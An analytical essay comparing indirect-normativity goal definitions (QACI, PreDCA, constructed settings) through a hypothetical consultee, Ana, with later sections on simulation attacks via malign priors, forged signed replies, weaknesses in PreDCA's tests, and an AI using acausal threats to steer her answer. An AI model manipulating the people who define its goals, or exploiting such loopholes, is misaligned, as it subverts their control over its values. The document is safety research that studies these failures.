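Even if a chain settles on an answer, that answer may depend on the order in which Ana read the arguments. Suppose one argument is that future people count equally, and another is that present needs come first because we are sure of them. If Ana accepts whichever she reads first and then finds the other unconvincing, each order leads to a stable answer, but the two answers conflict. Running many chains with the arguments in different orders would reveal this, but running one chain for longer would not.

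Learning can also change what a person cares about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would end up empty. More time would have helped the hunter-gatherer become chief, but depending on what he studied, it might also have given him interests he could not have predicted or even understood.

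Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When spread is high, he wants the AI to leave options open. He also suggests that distant conclusions should carry more weight as warnings than as instructions. If the thousandth Ana objected to spending the whole fund, for reasons today's Ana couldn't follow, the AI should take that more seriously than an equally obscure demand to spend it on something specific. Later in the same essay, he becomes less sure that such rules belong in an AI's initial design, because they might make it too hard to replace that design with a better one.

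He is firmer that an early system should not guess when spread and muddle are too great. It should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely. Leake and Persson's formula has no such threshold. If 60% of the weight leads to "equal shares" and 40% to "everything to the present", the simplest version averages the two scoring functions and ranks the AI's actions anyway. With the scores in the opening example, the AI would wait a month and study Ana's views. Waiting makes sense if the split reflects missing evidence about her. But further study won't remove a split that comes from the order of the arguments, so an AI that repeats the calculation every month could wait indefinitely.

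## How each definition changes the person consulted

More time can turn Ana into someone with different views, but each definition changes her before she starts to think by giving her particular memories and surroundings. Some also give her clues that she is hypothetical. These differences can determine what happens to the fund.

### Six versions of Ana

The table assumes that each definition works as its designers hope. For example, it assumes that QACI finds the right copy of the file and that the model fitted to Ana's brain scans behaves like her.

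| Definition | What she remembers | What she can notice | Who else changes | Whose answer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the laptop's file at 09:00 | Her real life | The backup still contains digits | Nobody, until the question reaches them | The real Ana's, in an office that contradicts itself |
| Backtracking | A past that led to the question | Usually nothing odd | Anyone in that past | An Ana's who may have had other opinions for months |
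| QACI's located message | Her real life, including the designers' briefing | The file is readable | Ideally nobody, until the question reaches them | Whoever signs the reply, normally Ana |
| Model in a constructed setting | Her life up to the scans | Her office is gone and her computer has no limits | Everyone else is absent | The simplest program's that fits the scans |
| Program given a new input | Her life up to where the program starts | Whatever the program and its input contain | Nobody outside the program | The program's |
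| Values inferred from policies | Her life before the AI influenced her | Nothing, because no question arrives | People affected by her imagined alternative choices | Nobody's: the AI infers a utility function |

The designers can make surgery, QACI and the program consult almost the same person. If they brief Ana, move the surgery back to the moment when a quantum device drew the digits, and start the program at that moment with the whole office inside it, then in all three an Ana with the same memories receives the question in the same office. Backtracking, the constructed setting and the inference from policies still differ from these three and from one another.

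The designers would be better off if they did not have to choose between breaking a law of nature and changing the past. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a theory that the philosopher Gallow published in 2023 to avoid that choice. The theory is meant to allow two claims to be true together in a deterministic world: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. The essay expresses doubt about the theory. Even if the theory is right about those two claims, it can't give the designers a complete day in Ana's life, which would still need either a broken law or a different past.

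### Ben's pension and Ana's budget

Suppose that at 08:30 Ben tells Ana his pension has collapsed. She has always favoured equal shares between generations, but with Ben upset at the next desk, she would reply "everything to the present". The designers finished scanning her brain a month earlier, so the scan does not reflect Ben's news.

Under surgery, Ana remembers the conversation and gives the whole fund to people alive today. A program that starts at 09:00 and includes the office gives the same reply. The model in the constructed setting has no information about Ben's pension, so it replies "equal shares". Backtracking may also lead to equal shares. If Ana asked for the question after months of reading about pensions, she has already come across many people like Ben, and one more may not change her mind. An AI that infers her values from years of decisions would probably favour equal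 shares too, and treat Ben's loss as one fact among many. Under QACI, Ana could give either reply, because the readable file gives her a reason to think that this Ben is as hypothetical as she is.

Ana knows more under surgery, but this is a weak reason to favour it, because Ben's news tells her very little about the fund. She already knew that pensions sometimes fail, and the news mainly makes the failure more vivid. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about defining value by what an idealised version of a person would value, gives an example in which vividness helps. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Ana's case is different because only one side has become vivid. She works near Ben and has no such contact with people born in 2150. The designers could correct this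 by describing a person from each generation in the file, or by choosing a more ordinary morning.

In a second case, Ana has managed a small charity budget for ten years. She spends all of it every December, and every January she writes to Ben that she should have saved half. If she received the fund question and had a day to think, she would reply "equal shares". The first five definitions would all return that reply, provided the consulted version of Ana has the same regrets.

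The inference from policies could easily reach the opposite conclusion, because it scores each utility function by how unusually well her policy serves it. Her spending serves a "present people only" function very well and an "equal shares" function badly. Her emails are also part of her behaviour, but they don't affect how much money anyone receives, so they barely change either score.

Here the reply seems better than the inference, because it gives Ana a chance to reject her own habit. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. A method based only on what people bring about would count Harriet's malice if she acted on it, and miss that she disowns it. But people also express generous regrets they don't mean. If the office offered to save half the budget automatically and Ana refused every year, her spending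 would be better evidence than her emails.

### What a readable file reveals

Ana may be able to work out that she is hypothetical. Under surgery without a briefing, the question looks like an ordinary one from a colleague, at least until she checks the backup. Under backtracking, someone in her history did send the question. In the constructed setting, the modeled person knows at once that something strange is going on. In QACI, the strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely a readable file would be in real life.

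If each character of ordinary English carries about 1.5 bits, there are about 2^75, or 4 × 10^22, readable messages of 50 characters. The probability that Ana's 100 random digits would spell out one of them is about 4 in 10^78, so she can rule out coincidence.

Ana can't rule out a prank. Suppose the chance that somebody planted a readable message in the real file is 1 in 10,000. If she thinks she was equally likely to be the real or the hypothetical Ana before she opened it, the odds are now 10,000 to 1 that she is hypothetical. But she might not weight the two equally, since the hypothetical Ana may exist only in a definition that nobody ever computes. If she gives that Ana a millionth of the real one's weight, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a prank. She can't learn from the file which weighting is right. Leake's dialogue uses the term "realityfluid" for how real something is, and one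 of its characters argues that a fictional world probably has much less of it than its author's world.

What she should do depends much less on this weighting. A careful answer wastes a day if the message is a prank, but it may determine what a powerful AI does if she is hypothetical, so even a 1% chance that she is hypothetical is a good reason to take the question seriously. When Leake's characters realise that they are fictional, they similarly decide to try to influence the world that contains their story, usually by cooperating with whatever its authors seem to be doing.

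Knowing this could improve Ana's answer. She might give a routine question five minutes between meetings, but if she thinks an AI will act on her reply, she has a reason to use the whole day and to stop worrying about what her boss will think. She would also be answering the question that matters to the designers. If she is 60% confident that equal shares are fair, she might write "equal shares" when asked for her opinion, but tell an AI to keep half the fund until somebody has studied the matter further.

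The same knowledge could also distort her answer. She might be too frightened to say anything that sounds risky, or she might enjoy the power. She might stop caring about the people around her. If she decides Ben isn't real, she may feel nothing when he tells her about his pension, even though her sympathy for people like him was one reason the designers chose her.

On balance, it seems better for her to know, provided the designers want instructions and not a sample of her everyday opinions. They can also prepare the real Ana by having her practise on planted questions, and see whether she panics or becomes careless about other people. Practice would not reproduce the full shock, because she would know that she was probably in real life.

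### Trying to hide the evidence

If the designers want her everyday opinions, they have to keep the file from revealing the situation. The simplest approach is not to brief her. She would then treat a readable file as ordinary work, but she wouldn't know to reply in formal mathematics and sign the reply. The designers would also be using her without her consent.

They could instead brief the real Ana and remove the briefing from the hypothetical Ana's memory. In Leake's dialogue, a character uses magic to erase everyone's memory of the conversation in which they learned they were fictional. The formula would have to find the memory of the briefing in Ana's brain, which is much harder than finding a file on a laptop. It would also have to remove whatever depended on that memory, such as her memory of the evening she spent discussing the project with Ben, or she would notice the gaps.

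A better method is to make readable files routine. Suppose the real Ana receives a file every morning containing a question drawn at random from a list of 1,000, followed by a long block of random digits that still identifies the file as hers. The goal uses a question from the same list, and she doesn't know which. She is then as likely to see the fund question if she is real as if she is hypothetical, so seeing it gives her no evidence either way. If the real Ana received questions on only half of mornings, seeing one would double the odds that she was hypothetical.

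This routine would change the real Ana too, since she would spend years answering questions. But the change would happen in the real world, where the designers could observe it and decide whether she was still the person they wanted to consult. The routine would also help only with the first question. If a later file contained notes from her fifty-seventh copy, or a request to score an AI's possible actions, she would know from the contents where she was.

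### When the supposition changes the answer

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone proposed QACI. Shope's *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978) found the same mistake in many philosophers' work, including Roderick Chisholm's theory of knowledge and John Rawls's definition of "good". The mistake, which Shope called the conditional fallacy, is to define a fact by what would happen under some supposition when the supposition would itself change that fact.

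Suppose we define "Ana has no opinion about the fund" as "if we asked Ana about the fund, she would say she had no opinion". She may have no opinion now but form one as soon as we ask. The definition then wrongly implies that she already has one. More generally, a definition of P as "if C happened, R would follow" goes wrong when C changes whether P is true. In QACI, P might be a claim about what Ana thinks is fair while she is an office worker with no power over the fund. C is the arrival of a readable file, which gives her reason to think she has a lot of power over it. Her reply, R, could be honest and still not describe the view she had before.

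The inference from policies mostly avoids this mistake. It involves working out what would happen if Ana acted differently, but not asking the altered Ana for her opinion, because the values to be inferred are the real Ana's.

Extra knowledge can cause the same trouble. The pseudonymous crazy88, who co-wrote an essay comparing Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition with theories of this kind, gives the example of a person who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Similarly, the real Ana might benefit from spending a month studying pensions. A version of her who had already studied them for a century would not want to, so a goal that simply copied that version's desires would give the month no value.

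One response is to avoid conditionals. Shope, in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, rejects Rawls's and Brandt's definitions mainly because they contain conditionals, and looks for an alternative that doesn't. An AI designer could try to avoid them by reading Ana's values directly from her brain. *On the limits of idealized values* explains why this is difficult. If a robot's programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular slot in its code, anyone can look there to see what it values. The essay assumes that people have no such slot and that their values, beliefs and habits are thoroughly mixed together. Somebody still has to choose a procedure for separating them.

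### Asking the ideal self for advice

The usual reply to the cinema example is that the informed person should give advice. She doesn't need to look up the film times, but she can tell her less informed self to do it. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" for a family of theories about a person's own good that the philosophers Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton developed. In Railton's version, what is good for you is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want your actual self to want.

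Designers can get some of the benefit by rewording the question. If they ask the hypothetical Ana "What do you want?", she may describe her own needs. They can instead ask "What should an AI do with the fund in a world where Ana never received this question?" so that she considers someone else's needs. Leake's opening request, for a way to score the AI's actions, already works like this. But better wording does not help if the process has damaged her judgment.

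Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such theories are unworkable. Two of his objections concern the experience an adviser would need. He holds that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. As crazy88 explains, the solution Sobel finds most plausible is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember all of them at the end. But he objects that suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, and that the process could drive the adviser insane.

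In QACI's chain of one-day copies, no copy remembers another's day, even at the end of the chain. No copy of Ana has to absorb a hundred sets of memories at once, so this particular risk of madness disappears. But no copy can compare two of those days first-hand. If one copy spends the day with a struggling pensioner and another with a family planning for its grandchildren, the last copy has only their notes.

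Rosati doubts that an adviser who fully appreciated very different lives could exist. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Someone who could fully appreciate both might have to be so changeable that she had no personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

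Removing ordinary limits is also dangerous. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may care about dividing the fund fairly because she knows what it is like to run short of money. A model of her with an unlimited computer would never run short of anything. Sobel's last objection is that a person used to a nearly perfect existence might decide, simply because of the contrast, that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Similarly, after a pleasant century in the constructed setting, Ana might think it matters little whether Ben has a pension.

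Even if the adviser is sane and wise, the real Ana may not care about her advice. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's account of the argument, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it. *On the limits of idealized values* imagines a more extreme adviser, "galaxy Joe", a version of the essay's author with a brain the size of a galaxy. He wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines for reasons no human can understand, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The author can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien.

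### How much idealisation to use

Norlin answers Rosati by proposing an adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati's arguments are about advisers who know everything about their options, so they might not apply to this one. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone has the available information and is free of emotional distress. For the fund, this favours giving the person consulted a calm and well-informed day rather than a century with an unlimited computer.

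Another answer is to use several advisers. Sobel also objects that the ideal self at one time may disagree with the ideal self at another, a problem known as "too many voices". crazy88 considers a parliament in which versions of a person from different starting times and life paths vote and trade. This deals with the disagreement without making anyone forget a life. But no member has lived every life, and if most paths lead to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad. The parliament also doesn't clearly answer the objection that an ideal self may despise ordinary lives. Leake and Persson's simplest formula, which averages scoring functions, resembles a parliament without trade.

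A third possibility is to accept some mistakes. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* points out that one premise of Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to be wrong. This is a very high standard, since people judge lives imperfectly all the time. Similarly, crazy88 argues that theories defining what is good must give the right answer in every case, but Yudkowsky's extrapolation can tolerate some error because it is only a way for an AI to find out what people value.

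The designers may treat Ana's reply as evidence about how to use the fund, but it is less clear that a formal goal can. For the AI, her reply determines how the fund should be used. If she makes a mistake, the AI will not try to work out what the right answer would have been. Small errors are therefore tolerable only if the reply itself leaves room to correct them, for example by keeping part of the fund for later decisions.

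Another question is why anyone should idealise Ana at all. *Against utilitarianism* quotes an argument that the philosopher David Enoch made in 2005. We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, we would have no reason to replace a failing battery. Similarly, the designers have this reason to make sure Ana is rested and informed only if there is something she could get wrong, such as an objective truth about fairness or just a fact about how the fund would affect people.

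*On the limits of idealized values* largely accepts this challenge. It concludes that, apart from ordinary mistakes about how to get what we want, hypothetical selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them. This suggests that the real Ana could say, before the launch, which versions of herself she would accept as advisers. She might trust herself after an honest briefing and a day in her own office, but not after a hundred years alone.

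This approach isn't perfect either, because she might exclude an adviser who has learned something she needs to know. The essay gives the example of an altruist who discovers that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. If he refuses to read it, he may be avoiding a kind of brainwashing or an insight. But the real Ana can explain her choice and change her mind before the launch, so her choice seems a better basis for the goal than whichever Ana the mathematics produces.

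### If an AI simulates her in detail

The definitions alone don't bring anyone into existence, because Ana's hypothetical reply can have a value even if nobody calculates it. But an AI might simulate her brain for the whole day to estimate that reply more accurately. If minds can run on computers, the simulation could be a conscious person who reads the question, works until 17:00 and then stops. A thousand chains of 365 copies, with each copy living from 09:00 to 17:00, would contain more than 300 years of experience. Researchers have reported simulations of tens of billions of neurons on thousands of graphics processors, but reproducing a particular person is a very different task.

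The definition affects how many people such a simulation would include. The constructed setting begins with only one person. Surgery and QACI would also include Ben, at least if Ana talks to him, and perhaps everyone he talks to. Backtracking may require simulating months or years of alternative history, with all the suffering in it. The inference from policies compares Ana's behaviour with random alternatives, and simulating those alternatives in detail could involve people she treats at random. The AI would need much less detail if it only had to work out how well each alternative served a utility function.

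crazy88 mentions responsibility for such beings as a possible concern about the parliament. One reply is that the AI doesn't need detailed simulations. Leake expects it to make reasonable guesses, and suggests that it could also ask real people. This is plausible for a short answer about the fund. It is less reassuring for a long mathematical reply, where one wrong symbol could change the scores of all the AI's actions.

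QACI's supporters also argue that an AI with good values would care about people inside its own computations as much as people outside them. According to Leake's dialogue, caring about the world requires being able to find beings whose welfare matters, however complicated the computation that contains them. But the AI may simulate Ana in order to learn her values. Also, in the dialogue's design, nobody tells the first AI to care about the world. It picks one high-scoring action, probably launching a better AI, and then stops. Its successor might care about simulated people, but the first AI would have no reason to avoid creating them while it worked.

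Supporters have suggested that the AI could save the simulated people, or recompute them later, and let them live in the good future they helped bring about. This would be much better than deleting them, but it would not undo their suffering. Ana can agree to the plan before the launch, and a copy who wakes with the same memories an hour later would probably agree too. Her consent is weaker evidence for a copy who has spent ten years alone, and it doesn't cover Ben.

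Kosoy's physicalist framework deals with simulated people more directly. Its values depend on which programs the universe runs, so an Ana inside a computer counts as much as one in an office. Because of the monotonicity problem, the original version would not count a million frightened copies of Ana as bad, but the later version can. The AI still has to learn that Ana would object to the copies before it can act on that, but it learns her values from her past behaviour and does not need to simulate a new day of her life.

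Designers could also forbid the AI from running any program too similar to Ana while it estimates her reply. That would make the estimate less accurate, and the designers would have to decide how much similarity to allow.

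## Copies, simulations and pressure on the answer

An AI that simulates Ana to estimate her reply knows that it is running a copy, but the definition can also pick out a copy by mistake. The company has a model of her, and powerful agents in some other universe might simulate her whole office. If the definition locates one of these copies instead of the real Ana, the counterfactual can work perfectly and still give the copy's answer rather than hers.

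### Which copies do harm

Most copies are harmless. Suppose the formula puts half its weight on the real laptop and half on a faithful simulation of the office. The fund question leads to "equal shares" in both, so the simulation doesn't change the average. Changing the server's backup instead of the laptop's file is a different mistake, which QACI should rule out because Ana can't sign a reply to a question she never saw.

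Copies are dangerous when whoever runs them can choose the reply. Suppose a rival company simulates Ana's office accurately, except that the simulated Ana writes "everything to the present" whenever a readable file arrives. Nobody could detect this by comparing the simulation with what happened in the real office, because no readable file arrived there. If the simulation gets 90% of the weight, the rival controls that share of the goal.

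### The simulation attack

Christiano described a version of this problem in which the simulators live in another universe. Kosoy explains it in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, and says that it sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it. Applied to Ana, the argument has five steps:

1. Some universe with simple laws contains intelligent agents with enormous computing power. A simplicity prior gives weight to every universe that a program can describe, so this one counts whether or not it is real in any ordinary sense.
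2. These agents want to influence our universe, and they can work out that somebody here is building a powerful AI.
3. They simulate the AI's surroundings, including Ana and everything the AI observes, and store the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons.
4. It takes fewer bits to describe their universe and that storage place than to describe our universe and how to read a camera or a laptop from its particles.
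5. The AI therefore gives most of its weight to the simulation and consults the Ana inside it.

The fourth step is the least familiar. Kosoy's "bridge rules" translate fundamental physics into what an AI observes. They are long because the laws of physics don't single out any one camera. In QACI, the program that reads Ana's file from a world-state does the same job. The table gives invented lengths for the two descriptions.

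| Part of the description | Our universe | The simulators' universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Which simulation to look at | None | 80 bits |
| How to read the observations | 300 bits | 120 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 700 bits |

If each extra bit halves the weight, saving 100 bits makes the simulation 2^100 times as likely as reality. Kosoy uses the same saving in her own example. The second row comes from Cole Wyeth, who once wrote a rebuttal of Christiano's argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth describes a simple universe called Adversaria that runs a huge number of simulations, so the hypothesis must also specify the right one.

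As with any simplicity prior, the saving depends on the language used to measure length. Sterkenburg (2026) holds in *Solomonoff Induction* that no prior is truly universal, because every prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. The designers could try to remove the simulators' advantage by choosing a language with a short command for "the memory of a laptop". But to write that command, they would have to describe a laptop in terms of fundamental physics, which QACI's search was supposed to do for them.

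Under QACI's formula, each bit saved multiplies a state's weight by four, so saving 100 bits multiplies it by about 10^60. But the weight also falls with the square of the number of steps it takes to reach the state. The simulators would therefore lose their advantage if their universe took 10^30 times as many steps to reach the simulated Ana as ours takes to reach the real one. Simulating a planet inside another universe is slow, but perhaps not by a factor of 10^30.

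### Why evidence doesn't help

In Kosoy's example, the simulators make the AI expect something horrible to happen unless it replaces itself with a program they have chosen. This expectation is false, but the AI has already replaced itself by the time it could find out.

Ana's case is worse, because nothing tests a prediction about her reply to a question she didn't receive. The simulators can reproduce everything that happened and interfere only after the fund question appears. This interference follows from what the simulators want, so the description doesn't need to include it, whereas a special rule about the fund in the laws of physics would add bits to the description.

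An AI that already knew its values could mostly ignore hypotheses that it is in a simulation. A participant in one discussion of Christiano's argument notes that an AI outside a simulation has much more influence than its copies inside, so it makes sense to act as if it is outside. But an AI with a formal goal is still working out what to value, and the simulators would attack that process. They could show it something that looks like Ana but has their values. The designers could tell the AI to disregard simulations, but they would first have to define mathematically which hypotheses count as simulations.

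A real AI's inability to run the full simplicity prior doesn't rule out this problem either. One commenter on Wyeth's essay argues that a version limited to short, fast programs keeps most of the prior's key properties, so it might keep this problem too. QACI also includes the exact prior in its goal, however roughly the AI estimates it. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* goes further and says that the argument doesn't depend much on this kind of prior.

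The second and fourth steps are still guesses, because nobody knows what agents in simple universes would want or how long the bridge rules for a laptop are. But the designers can't leave these questions open, because the formula gives weight to one Ana or another whether or not anyone knows the answers.

### QACI's observations, hashes and signatures

Leake is concerned about attacks from hostile AIs on Earth, including any that QACI itself might produce, and from alien superintelligences. *QACI the problem of blob location* requires the definition to find the real Ana even if an AI on Earth fills almost everything it can reach with fake questions and answers that are as easy to locate as possible. The essay's solution is to look only at times before the first instance of the AI.

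The 2023 formula instead uses the closest-in-time rule, which only compares matches found by the same pair of programs. Suppose Ana opens her file an hour after the first observation, and a hostile AI forges copies of the file and the second observation a year later. The forged file is 8,760 times as far away in time, which divides its weight by about 77 million. But if the AI stores it in a form that takes 14 fewer bits to describe, its weight rises by a factor of 4^14, or about 268 million. Other things being equal, the forgery then has more than three times the weight of the real file.

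The forger still needs a signed reply. Leake and Persson define the signed version of a reply π to a question q′ as

Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π,

where ∥ joins two strings together and the hash has a fixed length. Without the hash, the formula would favour whichever replies are easiest to find, and short strings turn up everywhere. Leake and Persson set three conditions for the hash:

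- The AI must be unable to compute it, even with clever tricks, while people outside the AI can. For example, it might require a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary ones. This prevents the AI from signing fake replies.
- Computing it must take longer than the programs that locate files can afford. Otherwise, such a program could make up a signed reply instead of finding one in the world.
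- It should be hard to find two inputs with the same hash, so that a signature on one reply doesn't also fit another.

The first condition may not last, because the hash can't stop a successor that the AI launches from using a quantum computer.

| Defence | What it blocks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two observations | Universes that contain Ana's digits by chance | A simulation of Earth that includes Wikipedia |
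| Closest match in time | Later copies stored in the same way as the real file | Later copies that are simpler to read |
| Costly hash | Fake replies from an AI that can't compute it | Anyone with the right computer, including the simulators |
| Signature tied to the question | Replies to other questions | A reply that an altered Ana signs |

A detailed simulation therefore gets past all four, because it contains Wikipedia, the file, Ana and the machine she uses to sign her replies.

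Leake also asks whether aliens in our own universe could forge any file by exploiting quantum randomness. If they used a quantum device to draw 100 random digits, they would get Ana's digits in only one branch of the universe in 10^100. Ana's own device also produced them in only one branch in 10^100, so the formula doesn't put the aliens at a disadvantage, and they could draw a trillion files for every one of hers. They would also have to match the observations, which is much harder if they know nothing about Earth. Leake suggests making the observations even harder to forge by letting them include anything the AI looks up on the internet, but thinks security concerns probably rule this out.

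If hostile locations still get some weight, Leake hopes the people consulted will find a decision theory that deals with them. Leake and Persson might also replace the simple average of scoring functions with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to resist threats. This could limit what a hostile minority gains, but it would probably do little for a real Ana with 1/2^100 of the weight.

### PreDCA's tests

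Under PreDCA, the AI looks for the attackers themselves. Agents who simulate the AI could have chosen not to, so they are precursors, just as Ana is. The AI checks all its precursors under each hypothesis. If any of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis as a probable simulation.

The earlier difficulty with certainty recurs if a hypothesis describes a universe where the simulators definitely run the AI. The original definition doesn't detect these simulators as precursors, so the AI would need Kosoy's soft counterfactuals to detect them.

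The AI also needs a classifier to sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. Aliens who could have invaded Earth a million years ago are precursors even in the ordinary universe. If the classifier labels them malign, the AI discards the true hypothesis. Kosoy asks that the classifier catch most malign hypotheses by weight, but this may not be enough. If simulations start with 2^100 times the weight of reality and the classifier misses only a trillionth of that weight, the simulations it misses still outweigh reality by a factor of about 2^60.

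Kosoy's second test identifies the user by a short causal loop. For example, if the AI requires exactly one agent to complete the loop within ten seconds and Ana takes eight, she passes only if no other agent also finishes within ten seconds. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubted that tests like these could exclude every attacker, and discussed several possible attacks with Kosoy.

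In one of them, the simulator pauses the simulation to react before Ana can. Kosoy replied that both would then count as users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis. Soto asked whether the simulator could also slow Ana down until she no longer counted as a user. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI sees, including Ana's responses, or the AI's observations will refute it. A small delay in some part of her brain that the AI can't observe might raise her time to nine seconds, but she would still count as one.

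Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation containing a crude version of Ana, detailed enough to fool the AI but too simple to count as an agent. The simulator could then be the only user. She suggested that the AI might need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent". Another possibility is that any version of Ana good enough to fool the AI would be an agent with similar values.

The nearest-user test also wouldn't detect simulators who changed Ana's values but never reacted to the AI, because the altered Ana would be the only user. Only the precursor test would exclude that hypothesis, unless Kosoy's third idea works.

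### The agreement conjecture

Aumann's agreement theorem is, roughly, that two rational people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability. It doesn't apply to an ordinary AI and its user, because each describes the world from its own point of view and so starts with a different prior. The simulation hypothesis explains what such an AI sees, because the AI is the machine the simulators want to attack. From Ana's position, the same evidence gives little reason to believe in simulators.

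Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe from outside and gives no agent a special position. Kosoy conjectures that two agents will then reach compatible beliefs under these conditions:

1. They share a physical universe.
2. Each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged place in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They may also need similar utility functions.

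A simulation that could fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed copy of Ana, who would have as much reason as the AI to think she was in a simulation. If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle on hypotheses that contain Ana and that she would also accept if she reasoned as well as the AI. Attackers could then no longer make the AI accept a hypothesis that Ana would reject.

This is a more attractive defence than a classifier because it doesn't require anyone to describe what attackers look like. Kosoy came to think that with it, the AI might not need a model of human thought or a separate filter for malign hypotheses, but she offered it only as a conjecture. The fifth condition could also make the argument circular, since the AI would need values like Ana's before the theorem could guarantee that it learned them. The fourth condition is a strong assumption about a human,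 because Ana's beliefs don't come from a simplicity prior and she may never have considered most of the hypotheses the AI takes seriously.

### Soto's other objections

Soto mainly worries that PreDCA still has to search a huge space of hypotheses and exclude all the bad ones, which is the problem it was meant to avoid. The table lists this objection and three others.

| Soto's objection | Kosoy's reply | What the reply rests on |
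|---|---|---|
| The bridge transform detects programs whose outputs the world reveals, even if they aren't running | A world with a person in it reveals much more than one output | How the transform is defined |
| Attackers could look almost human, so a model of human thought would have to be very precise | The AI may not need such a model | The unproved agreement theorem |
| There are too many possible attacks to exclude | Cryptographic protocols already resist vast numbers of possible attacks | A theorem she hopes to prove |
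| A hostile process could arise in the way the AI updates its hypotheses, outside any single hypothesis | The AI will use an algorithm that converges on the right hypothesis | A mathematical guarantee for a future algorithm |

Soto illustrated the first objection with two programs. One searches for a model of a mathematical theory, which would show the theory is consistent. The other searches for a contradiction in the same theory, simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the search succeeds, and reports whether the person screamed. If one of the searches is sure to succeed, each program's output reveals the other's. Soto asked how the AI could tell whether the simulated person exists. Kosoy replied that if the person exists, the universe also contains information about everything else they do, and the transform would detect that information.

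This is her strongest reply, and it helps with Ana's copies. A model that predicted only her final message would not count as Ana, because it wouldn't show the many other things her program does during the day. But the AI would need another way to tell Ana apart from a model that reproduced all of those things, since that model would count as her.

The comparison with cryptography is fair in one respect, since a proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of. But most cryptographic proofs assume the attacker has limited computing power, while agents in an imaginary universe have as much as their universe allows. Kosoy accepts that any such guarantee would hold only under its assumptions, and she had not yet worked out what they would be.

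Soto also points out that the framework doesn't determine how many times a universe runs the same program. This may help, because simulators shouldn't gain extra influence by running Ana a billion times instead of once.

### Influence without causes

The AI might also have an incentive to change the answer, since some goals are easier to achieve than others. In most of these proposals, the AI can't affect Ana through ordinary causation, and destroying the records of her life would only make its estimate of the answer worse.

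However, she can think about the AI. In the discussion of Christiano's 2012 construction, one reader worried that the AI could use "acausal control" to make the hypothetical person choose a goal that is easy to maximise. If she predicts what the AI will do and lets the prediction affect her reply, that reply depends on the AI's program, even though no signal passes between them. The reader came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

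Another reader replied that the AI can't control someone who doesn't listen to it, so the person should take no input from the AI, avoid running it, and give her answer blindly. On this view, simulating the AI is as reckless as running any other dangerous program, so the worry is not a new one.

To see how much the reply achieves, suppose Ana favours equal shares, but this goal is hard to carry out and the AI can score at most 0.8 on it. Under "everything to the present", it can score 1. An obedient AI pursues whichever goal she chooses, while a threatening AI would waste the fund if she chose equal shares.

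| | Ana doesn't predict the AI | Ana predicts the AI and gives in to threats |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | "Equal shares", score 0.8 | "Equal shares", score 0.8 |
| Threatening AI | "Equal shares", score 0 | "Everything to the present", score 1 |

The threat benefits the AI only if Ana predicts it and gives in. If she doesn't look, a threatening AI does worse than an obedient one, so the AI has no reason to make threats. The same is true if she looks but reliably refuses, though that is harder to guarantee for a frightened person.

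The AI's decision theory matters too. If it evaluates its actions by surgery on its own behaviour, it treats Ana's reply as fixed and finds no benefit in making a threat. An AI that uses functional decision theory would take into account that her prediction depends on its program.

The people in Christiano's constructed setting cannot ignore the AI forever, because the number the setting outputs can guide the AI only if it depends on what the AI does. Christiano said that once these people are powerful enough, they will let the AI in, because this is how they control it. The reader who had defended blind answers then said that the AI should be able to affect its score but not the people who decide how to score it. Ana could meet this condition by writing the scoring rule before working out what the AI does.

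A third participant thought that Christiano saw this separation as a safety precaution that the people inside might later relax. Once they understood enough theory, they might partially simulate the AI to see how it would behave under different rules. That could help them avoid a rule that the AI would exploit, but it would also expose them to any threats the AI made, which can work only if someone sees them.

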